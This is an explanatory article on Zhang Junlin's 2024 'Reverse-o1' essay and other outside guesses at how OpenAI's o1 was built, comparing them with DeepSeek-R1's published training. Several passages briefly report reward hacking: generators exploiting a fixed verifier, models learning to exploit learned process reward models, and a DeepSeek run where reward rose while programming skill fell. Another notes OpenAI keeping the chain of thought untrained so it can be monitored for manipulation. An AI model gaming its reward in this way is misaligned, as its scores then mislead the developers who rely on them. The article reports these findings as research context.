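# Zhang Junlin's "Reverse-o1": a 2024 attempt to infer how OpenAI's o1 was built

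## The essay and what was publicly known about o1 in September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published test scores, a brief description of the training and a few samples of the model's reasoning, but did not disclose the details of the method. Over the following weeks, people outside the company published guesses about how it worked. Zhang Junlin, of the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, wrote one of the longer ones, an essay in Chinese that proposed a design called Reverse-o1.

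The account below relies on a short third-party summary of the essay on the website besthub.dev, not on Zhang's own text. The summary uses the name Reverse-o1 but doesn't name Zhang or give a date, so the attribution to Zhang and the date of September 2024 come from elsewhere. The summary may also have dropped some qualifications, so some of the claims below may be more cautious in the original.

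Zhang had already written about language models in *Paradigm Shifts in Large Language Model Research and Future Directions*, an essay published after ChatGPT appeared. In it, Zhang argued that Chinese laboratories had fallen behind mainly because they understood the development of language models differently, and only partly because they lacked computing power. The byline describes Zhang as head of new-technology research and development at Weibo, but the page is undated, so it doesn't establish which post Zhang held in 2024. Two research papers list Junlin Zhang of Sina Weibo as last author, presumably the essayist, given the matching name and employer. *FiBiNet++* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2022) shrank a model that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement, and *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters.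 Zhang was therefore very probably at Weibo when the o1 essay appeared, though these documents don't show in what post.

According to *Decoding OpenAI o1* (Baobao Algorithm Notes), Zhang wanted to reconstruct o1's architecture, its training and the steps it takes to answer a user's question, and to ask what such a model would mean for safety training and for small models. The resulting design, Reverse-o1, couples a language model to a component that picks the next kind of reasoning move from a fixed list. Zhang took the idea for that component from AlphaZero, a program that plays board games.

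### The ideas behind the guesses

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so writing out intermediate steps can help the model with later ones. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought, and it is "hidden" when the user sees only a summary of it or nothing. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) traces the "think step by step" trick to the May 2022 paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The trick was then only a way of wording the request.

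In reinforcement learning, the model tries outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in ten steps and gets a sign wrong at step four. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it penalizes the three correct steps before the error as well as the error itself, and training needs many attempts to identify which habits help. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so it can penalize step four directly. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert points out that the trainer can also restart the solution from the first bad step and so collect several attempts that share a beginning but differ in reward. The drawback is that a person or program has to judge every step, whereas outcome rewards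 in mathematics need only an answer key.

A scorer is also useful after training. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N candidate outputs and the scorer keeps the one it rates highest. If each candidate is right with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 10% and N = 20, this is 88%. A perfect scorer would therefore raise accuracy from 10% to 88%, while a scorer that can't tell good from bad would leave it at 10%. Generating extra candidates is one way to use test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

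AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, combines learning with search more tightly. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a policy (a probability for each legal move) and a value (an estimate of how the game will end). The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores a tree of possible continuations over many trials. In each trial it works down the tree, choosing at every position the move *a* with the highest

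Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after that move, P(a) is the policy's probability for it, N(a) is the number of trials that have gone through it, N is the number of trials through the position, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have done well and moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When a trial reaches a new position, the program uses the network's value estimate instead of playing the game out to the end. After the search, AlphaZero chooses among the moves it visited most. Training then moves the policy towards those visit counts and the value estimate towards the actual result of the game, so a better network produces better searches, which give the network better examples to learn from.

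### What OpenAI disclosed

The main public document was OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), posted on release day. It described a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that works on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI wrote that this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. The post did not say where the reward came from or whether any kind of tree search was involved, and most of the guessing that autumn was about those two omissions.

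Two charts accompanied the description, one plotting accuracy on a mathematics exam against compute used in training and the other against compute used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each further gain requires a multiple of the compute already used. OpenAI described the compute used while answering only as time spent thinking, which could mean longer chains of thought, more candidates or both.

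The exam was the 2024 AIME, a 15-question qualifier for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each answer is a whole number, so the exam is easy to mark by machine.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model | 12% |
| o1, one sample per problem | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 samples | 83% |
| o1, 1,000 samples re-ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

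The post is not quite consistent in its figure for GPT-4o, which the appendix lists as 9.3%. The appendix also lists o1-preview, the version people could use in September, at 44.6% with one sample.

The 93% result used best-of-N sampling with N = 1,000, so OpenAI evidently had a scorer good enough to find correct answers among many samples. OpenAI used a similar method at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it entered a version of o1 trained further on programming. The system sampled many programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit, partly with a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while submitting at random would have averaged 156. In both cases the selection was applied from outside to finished outputs, so neither result shows that o1 selects among candidates inside a single answer. The jump from 12% to 74% involved no outside selection.

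OpenAI also decided to show users a model-generated summary instead of the raw chain of thought. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the chain for signs of, for example, manipulation. Such monitoring works only if the model writes its reasoning freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain to follow its policies or users' preferences. Willison noted that users still paid for the hidden text, because OpenAI billed these "reasoning tokens" as output. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for suitable requests.

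### What the essay's clues can establish

According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, Reverse-o1 is based on public hints, system cards, price differences and an analogy with AlphaZero. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

OpenAI's public statements are the firmest evidence, and they show that reinforcement learning shaped o1's chain of thought. The habits OpenAI described also look a lot like the moves on Zhang's list, such as decomposing a problem and checking a result. But a model can learn such habits as ordinary patterns of text, without a separate component to choose among them. Zhang's inference that o1 had at least three components also conflicts with a statement from an OpenAI representative, who told developers, as Interconnects reported, that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert suspected that this wasn't the whole story, and he may be right, but an inference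 from indirect signs shouldn't easily outweigh a direct statement from the developer.

A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model. It is good evidence of how the model behaves under those tests. It would help establish the number of components only if it named them, and the summary cites no passage that does.

Prices are much harder to interpret. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview. Zhang took the price differences between models as a sign of several components, including a pool of auxiliary models whose size varied between o1-mini and o1-preview. Lambert argued nearly the opposite, that charging by the token suggested one model doing everything, because calls to separate reward models would vary from step to step and make a flat price per token awkward. Since two informed readers inferred opposite architectures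 from pricing, it probably can't show which is right. Prices also reflect profit margins and scarce hardware.

Yuxuan Tong's collection of mostly first-hand material includes a remark that o1-mini can explore more thought chains than o1-preview. One would expect the reverse if the more expensive model had the larger pool of searchers. But the difference could also come from the output limits, which Willison recorded as 65,536 tokens for o1-mini and half that, 32,768, for o1-preview.

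The AlphaZero analogy suggests hypotheses about o1 but is hardly evidence for them. Cao Yu, a Chinese AI blogger, was sympathetic to the analogy but described its weaknesses in *OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线推演* (roughly, "Working out the technical route of OpenAI o1's self-play RL"), which AITNT reposted on 21 September 2024. In a board game, judging a move is easier than finding a good one, whereas even a tiny language model can write pages of "proof" of a famous conjecture, and the hard part is checking each line. A game also has a defined end, while OpenAI had disclosed nothing about how o1 determines that its reasoning is finished. Cao's case for the analogy rested partly on the career of Noam Brown, a leading figure in OpenAI's reasoning work who had made his name with programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy. Cao thought that top researchers' ideas evolve without sudden jumps.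 Brown's background makes an interest in self-play and search likelier, but it doesn't show what OpenAI shipped.

### Other guesses that autumn

In his first post, Lambert guessed that o1 searches while it answers. For each reasoning step, the model would write several candidate continuations in parallel, rate them and carry on from the best, with one network serving as both generator and process reward model. The number of candidates would be fixed for users, but OpenAI could raise it internally to produce its test-time curve. Lambert based this on the high price of a model that was probably no bigger than GPT-4o, and on the shape of the curve, which he thought did not look like the result of just writing more tokens. The argument from the curve is weak, because longer chains can also be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Lambert also gave a good reason to doubt his guess, which is that serving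 infrastructure suits text that only moves forward, and going back to edit earlier text would be harder to run at scale.

Cao's account centred on self-play between a generator, which writes reasoning, and a verifier, which criticises it in words as well as scores. Cao argued that both had to improve together because a generator soon learns to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed verifier. Cao sketched one version that keeps the two as separate models and another that starts both from the same model and merges them at the end. Cao thought the merged version more likely because OpenAI would then have only one model to deploy. For the answering stage, Cao thought the most probable method was guided search, which would generate many candidates and long chains of reasoning within a set budget. Cao warned readers not to build either version straight from the description and disclaimed responsibility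 if their companies failed as a result.

Zhu Xiaolin disagreed about search, according to *Decoding OpenAI's o1*, an undated summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes that cites a paper from October 2024. Zhu guessed that o1 writes a single long chain of thought when it answers, with no tree search or team of agents, but thought both methods could be used in training. Several copies of a model, with different instructions for planning, criticism and verification, could produce long examples to learn from, and MCTS might make the training more efficient. Zhu also doubted that pure self-play like AlphaZero's would be enough, because a language model has to deal with human-like data.

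The best public evidence on this disagreement was the handful of raw chains OpenAI released as samples. Cao reproduced one of about 2,950 words, in which o1-preview breaks a cipher. Each pair of letters in the cipher stands for the letter halfway between them. For example, *o* is letter 15 and *y* is letter 25, so *oy* gives letter 20, which is *t*. The model tries an anagram, alternate letters and sums before it tries averages. Near the end it counts 22 letters in the last word, fails to pair them correctly, recounts and gets 20. Lambert saw a search over ideas in such passages, and in a loose sense they are one. But the failed attempts all stay in the text, and a procedure that kept only the best-rated continuation at each step would presumably have removed many of them. The samples fit Zhu's single chain better, although OpenAI chose them and they don't show what else was running alongside.

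There was much less disagreement about rewards. Zhang, Lambert, Cao and Zhu all expected OpenAI to have trained o1 with some form of feedback on individual steps, but OpenAI's announcement did not confirm this.

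## The proposed design: several models, thought factors and tree search

According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, Zhang's design for o1 had three kinds of model. A main language model would write the reasoning, another would condense the hidden chain of thought into the summary users see, and a pool of auxiliary models, probably search agents, would explore alternatives. The pool's size would depend on the product. A second summary on besthub.dev, published under the name Architect, appears to describe the same essay and gives more detail on how the parts fit together.

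### From question to answer

Reverse-o1 treats reasoning like a board game. The state is the question plus any hidden reasoning so far, like the position in chess. A move is a thought factor, one of a fixed set of reasoning steps such as decomposing the problem, proposing a hypothesis, checking a result or correcting an error. Reverse-o1 adds two outputs to a language model, similar to the "policy head" and "value head" of AlphaZero's network described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). The policy head gives a probability for each thought factor. The value head estimates the chance that the reasoning so far will lead to a correct answer. After the policy head picks a factor, the language model writes a segment of text to match, and the longer text becomes the next state.

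Suppose the question asks for the smallest positive number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. The policy head might favour decomposition, and the model would write that numbers such as 3, 8 and 13 meet the second condition. The model might then propose 13 as a hypothesis, check it, and find that it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The value estimate should then drop, and the policy head should shift towards error correction. The model would next try 8, which meets both conditions.

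Zhang proposed letting the model consider several options at each step instead of committing to its first choice. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) would explore different sequences of thought factors. For the wording, best-of-N sampling would generate several candidate segments, and a process reward model (PRM) would select the best one.

Architect describes the process as three stages called Think, Summarize and Answer, with the model basing its final answer on the summary. In its launch post, OpenAI said only that users see a "model-generated summary", which doesn't establish that a separate model writes it. A separate model seems likely, though, because OpenAI was not training the reasoning to follow its policies, and having a second model rewrite it for users would be a natural solution.

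The order of the stages is more doubtful. OpenAI wrote that it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer, which suggests that o1 answers from the full chain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes later models, with downloadable weights, that work this way. The same model writes its reasoning in an "analysis" channel and its answer in a "final" channel. If o1 did the same, the summary was only for the reader and played no part in reaching the answer.

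### One selection, worked through

Reverse-o1 would use AlphaZero's formula, Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)), to choose which thought factor to explore. Neither summary gives an example, so the numbers below are illustrative and don't come from Zhang. They assume c = 1 and N = 10 trials so far, which makes √N about 3.16.

| Thought factor | Q | P | Trials | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
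| Decompose the problem | 0.50 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 × 3.16 / 7 = 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Propose a hypothesis | 0.40 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 × 3.16 / 4 = 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Check the result | 0.45 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 3.16 / 2 = 0.32 | 0.77 |

The search explores "check" next because its average comes from only one trial and is still unreliable, even though "decompose" has a higher average value and a much higher probability. If the new trial returns a value of 0.30, the average for "check" falls to 0.375 and its score to about 0.60, so the search goes back to "decompose", which now scores 0.74. If the trial returns 0.90 instead, the score for "check" rises to about 0.90 and the search explores it again.

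The search uses these scores only to choose what to explore next. AlphaZero chooses its actual move from the final visit counts, and "decompose" would still lead with six after eleven trials. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero ran 800 trials per move in training. They suggested that the method tolerates an imperfect network because errors in the value estimates tend to cancel out when the search averages over many positions.

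### What a short list of moves achieves

A tree of individual tokens would be too wide to search. The gpt-oss models, for example, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which allows about 40 billion two-token continuations. By comparison, AlphaZero's network represents chess with 4,672 possible moves, most of them illegal in any given position. If each step were chosen from a list of ten thought factors, there would be only 10,000 possible four-step sequences, even though four steps might cover several hundred tokens of text.

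But the tree is this small only because it leaves out the wording. "Check the result" names an activity, which the model could do well or badly. In chess, a move from a given position always leads to the same new position. Silver and colleagues also gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of the game and score the result. A search over thought factors has no such rules. The same factor can produce different text each time, so its average value mixes good and bad attempts. Best-of-N sampling would reduce this problem if the PRM could recognise the bad attempts.

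The design also assumes that someone can list the useful reasoning moves in advance, and that reasoning divides neatly into them. Neither assumption is obviously true, even for mathematics. A person halfway through a calculation often notices an error, changes the plan and carries on within a sentence or two.

A search can also keep the tree small without a fixed list of moves. *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of 2024 lecture slides by Rush and Ritter, describes a version of MCTS in which the language model itself proposes roughly five next steps whenever the search reaches the edge of the tree. The search picks one at random, lets the model continue to a final answer, and then updates the counts of trials and successes along the path. Nobody has to define the moves in advance, because the model proposes only steps to which it assigns a high probability. The need for a manageable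 tree is therefore a good reason to search over steps instead of tokens, but a weak reason to expect thought factors.

Either version would take a lot of computation. AlphaZero ran 800 trials in chess in about 40 milliseconds. If Reverse-o1 wrote four candidate segments of 50 tokens in each trial, 800 trials would take 160,000 tokens to choose a single step. The output limit for o1-preview was 32,768 tokens for the entire response, including hidden reasoning. OpenAI could have used far fewer trials, or not counted discarded text toward the limit, but a search near AlphaZero's scale would have been hard to sell at o1's prices.

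### Where o1's reasoning moves came from

Soon after the release, three members of the o1 team explained how these habits appeared in the model. They were speaking on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said the team had often discussed how to get a model to backtrack, recognise its mistakes and try different approaches. When they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, it developed these abilities "almost emergently". Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to get models to solve mathematics problems, and had helped to build several "bespoke systems" to do it. A model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. Its chains of thought included passages where it got stuck, wrote that something was wrong and took a step back, which Lightman had not expected from a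 model that only predicts the next token.

This is fairly strong evidence against a policy head with a fixed list of moves. If OpenAI had built a component to select "correct an error", its researchers would hardly have been surprised when the model corrected errors. Their account is incomplete, since the interviewers acknowledged that the team could say only so much in public, but it is hard to reconcile with Zhang's design. Lambert saw something similar outside OpenAI when his team trained a model called Tulu 3 for longer than was useful, with rewards only for correct outcomes. The model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain.

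The gpt-oss models allow a more direct check, although on a later generation. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3, o1's successor. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.83 billion parameters. OpenAI counts 114.71 billion in the feed-forward layers, 0.96 billion in attention and 1.16 billion in the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. These add up to the total, with no entry for a policy head over thought factors or for a value head. The model does have a learned selector that sends each token through 4 of 128 "expert" blocks in a layer, but the blocks are parts of the network, not reasoning moves. It's possible that o1 had extra heads and OpenAI later dropped them, but they evidently aren't necessary, because gpt-oss-120b outscores o1 on the 2024 AIME without them.

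### Whether o1 searched while answering

Others besides Zhang also thought that o1 searched while answering. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, speculated that OpenAI was applying search or backtracking to the reasoning tokens, and Lambert first guessed that o1 used a shallow search with a scorer. By December 2024 Lambert had changed his mind. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he explained how OpenAI could have built o1 with one model, a single chain of thought and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

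The main obstacle was the chart on which o1's accuracy rises with test-time compute. It seems to imply that OpenAI could control the amount of compute, and changing the number of branches in a search would be an obvious way to do so. Lambert answered that OpenAI might not have needed to control it. OpenAI could have run the model many times on each problem, with some runs happening to finish after 2,000 tokens and others after 20,000, then grouped the runs by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. If longer reasoning helps, this would produce a rising curve like OpenAI's without any search. Lambert added that every problem needs enough runs, presumably because hard problems produce both longer chains and more mistakes. If the groups of long runs contained mostly hard problems, the curve could fall even though extra thinking helped on each problem.

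One difficulty with this as an account of what OpenAI did is that test-time compute can be adjusted without a search. The launch post says that OpenAI ran its evaluations on the "maximal test-time compute setting" unless it said otherwise, so some kind of adjustable setting apparently existed. Lambert also mentioned that a prompt might tell the model how long it can write, and the gpt-oss models have almost exactly that. A developer inserts a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" into the instructions, and the model writes a shorter or longer chain. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scores 56.3% on the 2024 AIME at the low setting, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. OpenAI reported that accuracy on most tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the chain's length. Lambert's first post had treated a curve of this shape as a sign of search, but the gpt-oss results largely remove that argument.

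Two brief, second-hand remarks from OpenAI also support this. Its representative had already told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", as Interconnects reported at the time. When OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese said the o-series models were still "just" large language models with reinforcement learning added, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

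OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is much more informative, because it compares answering strategies designed by people with those learned by a model. It describes o1 as "a large language model trained with reinforcement learning" that improves its solutions within a single sample, partly by writing and running code. (OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code.) OpenAI designed a more elaborate strategy for o1-ioi, the version it entered in the 2024 informatics olympiad. For each part of a problem, OpenAI sampled 10,000 programs from the model and ran them on 256 test inputs that the model had helped generate. It then grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups with the help of a learned scorer and submitted the best candidates.

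The ratings on Codeforces, a programming competition site, show how much each addition contributed.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1258 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with further training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection strategy | 2214 |
| Early version of o3, without hand-designed strategies | 2724 |

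Selection therefore helped a lot, as Zhang would have predicted, but OpenAI added it outside the model for a particular kind of contest. On the olympiad problems, o3 did better with a much simpler method. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute. This scored 395.64 points, while o1-ioi scored 213 with the same submission limit. OpenAI also found that o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and compare its output with that of a faster one. This check takes place in the chain of thought and partly replaces the hand-made test procedure.

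If o1 had used tree search, OpenAI would probably have mentioned it in a paper on exactly this subject. The omission isn't proof, and OpenAI could have added extra sampling to the product without saying so. But the simplest reading of all these statements is that o1 wrote one chain of thought from beginning to end.

That leaves little need for a pool of auxiliary models. Its main advantage would have been speed. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Brown (2026) notes that a chain of thought is serial, so waiting time eventually becomes a bottleneck, while best-of-N sampling runs in parallel and is faster but uses compute less efficiently. A range of products doesn't require pools of different sizes either. The two gpt-oss models differ in network size, and each has the same three effort settings.

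### Search during training

OpenAI's statements describe the finished model and give much less information about how OpenAI trained it. Training could easily have included a value estimate. In PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Architect also mentions, a value model learns to predict the eventual reward from the text so far, which is close to what Zhang's value head would estimate. Developers can discard the value model after training because they don't need it to generate text, so its absence from gpt-oss doesn't show whether OpenAI used one in training. PPO needs no separate policy head, because the language model itself is the policy and its moves are tokens.

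OpenAI could also have used tree search to produce training examples. Rush and Ritter describe a method that runs a tree search on a problem, writes out the wrong turns and the backtracking as one long text, and trains the model on it. The model then learns to imitate a search within a single chain. A commenter on Lambert's December post suggested a simpler version, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers and the developer builds a chain that starts with a worse answer and then turns to the better one. Rush and Ritter warned that the model may learn to ignore the failed attempt, and that the mistakes in the examples may not resemble the ones it makes.

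Brown described abilities that emerged from longer thinking, which makes it less likely that o1 learned to backtrack mainly from examples like these, though OpenAI may have used some. Lambert flatly said that OpenAI did not run MCTS during training, but he was judging from how awkward the method is for language, not from inside knowledge. DeepSeek later tried MCTS and ran into difficulties, which gives his judgment some support.

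## Rewards and training data, and the test that DeepSeek-R1 provided

Reverse-o1 would work only if training produced a model that reasons well and a scorer that can distinguish good reasoning from bad. According to Architect, Zhang guessed that OpenAI first pre-trained a new model from scratch, teaching it to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Zhang expected OpenAI to have weighted that collection heavily towards STEM papers, code and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, would then have taught it to follow instructions. The last stage would have been reinforcement learning, with a process reward model (PRM) scoring the steps of the hidden chain of thought and an output reward model (ORM) scoring the outcome, for example +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

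Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) cited Reverse-o1 and made a similar guess in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap from Fudan University for reproducing o1. They thought OpenAI was more likely to have used a PRM than an ORM for mathematics and code, where chains of reasoning are long. This was reasonable given OpenAI's published research. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, whose first author, Lightman, was on the o1 team, showed that step-level supervision can improve mathematical reasoning, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

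Zhang also had to explain where the example chains of thought came from, because ordinary worked solutions rarely include the wrong turns. Architect lists three likely sources:

- People could write solutions that explicitly mark errors and correct them.
- A developer could take fragments written by people and extend them with MCTS or best-of-N sampling.
- A model could start from finished code or a formal proof and write the natural-language reasoning that leads to it.

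Working backwards has the advantage that the answer is already known to be correct. But a model that already has the answer may write reasoning that is too direct, with few of the dead ends from which a model could learn to recover.

### Scoring steps without human graders

A PRM needs many scored steps, and paying people to score them is expensive. Zhang suggested searching from a step known to be correct and measuring how many of its continuations succeed. Wang, Li and colleagues had already built a simpler version in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). They cut a solution off after a given step, let a model finish it eight times, and compared the answers with the answer key.

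Suppose six of the eight continuations from one step reach the right answer, but only two of eight do from the next step. The scores are 0.75 and 0.25, so the solution probably went wrong at the second step. Eight samples give only a rough estimate, though. The standard error of each score is about 0.15, so a drop from 0.75 to 0.25 is suggestive, while a drop to 0.625 would mean very little.

Wang and colleagues also defined a cruder "hard" score, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Both steps in the example would score 1, so the hard score would miss the error. The researchers still trained their PRM on hard scores because they could do so with ordinary language-model training, without changing the model.

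Neither score measures correctness directly. A true but unhelpful step lowers the success rate, while a false step can still score well if the model notices the mistake and recovers. This second problem is particularly relevant to a model like o1, which often corrects itself. Zeng and colleagues also point out that the scores depend on the model that writes the continuations, so old scores become less reliable as training changes that model. They cite an experiment in which scores derived from a different model made training worse.

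The method also uses a lot of computation. At eight continuations per step, scoring a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to find the first error in a wrong solution with less computation. The search starts by testing the midpoint. If no continuation from there succeeds, the error is very likely in the first half; otherwise the search moves to the second half. Repeating this finds the error among 16 steps in about four tests, or 32 continuations.

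Step scores did help in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, solved 28.6% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised this to 31.3% with outcome scores and to 33.0% with step scores. However, the outcome scores came from a learned model that estimated whether a solution was correct. Checking the answer against a key during training would be more reliable, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later did this.

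### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published an account of it in *Nature* that September. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek described its training in detail and let people download the models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. R1-Zero was trained without any example solutions, to test how far reinforcement learning could go on its own. R1's training added several stages to make the model pleasant to use.

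DeepSeek started R1-Zero from V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Simple programs computed the rewards by comparing mathematical answers with a key, running code against tests and checking that the output had the right format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model can learn to score highly on them without reasoning better. The supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes 26,000 mathematics questions, each with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

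The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward *r* is converted into an "advantage", a measure of how much better it did than the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer's advantage is about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answer more likely and the text of the others less likely, with limits on how much the model can change in one update. Rewards of +1 and −1, as in Zhang's ORM, would produce the same advantages.

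If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no signal. This is one reason later developers often kept only questions that their model solved roughly 20% to 80% of the time, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 5*.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also penalizes the good steps in a wrong answer. But those steps also appear in correct answers, so over enough samples the rewards can still favour them. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a value model to predict success from a partial answer. DeepSeek argued that this prediction is especially difficult for long chains of thought, because the model writing the answer may later reverse what it wrote at the start. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO performed almost as well as GRPO, but only after careful tuning.

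During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, although DeepSeek had not trained it on a list of thought factors or on examples of self-correction. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

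R1-Zero was less useful as a product, partly because it mixed languages and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in stages.

| Model | What DeepSeek had added | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
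| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 reasoning and general examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 87.6% |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how other models respond to everyday instructions. The extra stages mostly improved performance on this kind of task, and the final AIME score is only about two points above R1-Zero's.

### The three data sources compared with R1's

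R1's data partly matches Zhang's list. People helped write the first set of chains, but they mainly rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, and other models then imitated the rewrites. DeepSeek said its main motive was user experience. R1-Dev1's AIME score fell sharply, which also suggests that this data didn't supply the reasoning ability, though DeepSeek attributed the fall to the small size of the set. DeepSeek was wary of human solutions because they often leave out reflection and checking. The annotators in Zhang's account were meant to fill that gap by marking errors and corrections.

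About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were on reasoning. To make them, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from an earlier version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. This is close to Zhang's second source, except that DeepSeek used best-of-N sampling and an answer check instead of a tree search. The closest match to his third source is a set of logic questions that DeepSeek built from programming problems and their test cases. DeepSeek worked backwards from code to create questions with checkable answers, whereas Zhang expected OpenAI to create the reasoning itself.

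### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

DeepSeek also tried both of the methods that Zhang had expected to find in o1. It gave three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The model learns to exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to prevent this uses more computing power and complicates the whole process.

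DeepSeek found PRMs useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search, but found that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small compared with the extra computation. The team also had plenty of relevant experience. Peiyi Wang, lead author of *Math-Shepherd*, worked on it as an intern at DeepSeek and later did much of the central work on R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's published evidence for the third reason is indirect. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, but the scorer rated general helpfulness. A PRM could fail in the same way, as *VeriGate* (2026) also warns, but the run doesn't show how quickly it would.

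The MCTS experiment resembled Reverse-o1 fairly closely. DeepSeek prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, searched over them using a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. It planned to repeat the cycle, as AlphaZero does. To keep the tree manageable, DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each position, but the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model, which guided every step, was also hard to train well. DeepSeek concluded that MCTS could improve answers when paired with an existing value model, but that getting a model to keep improving through its own searches remained a major challenge.

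These accounts are only a few paragraphs long and give no scores, so it's hard to tell how much the failures depended on the implementation. DeepSeek wrote that its failures don't mean the methods can't work.

### From R1 to o1

R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. On the 2025 exam, which was newer and so less likely to have leaked into the training data, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. o1 also led on a set of graduate-level science questions, by 75.7% to 71.5%. These differences are small enough to show that a developer could get close to o1's performance without a PRM or tree search.

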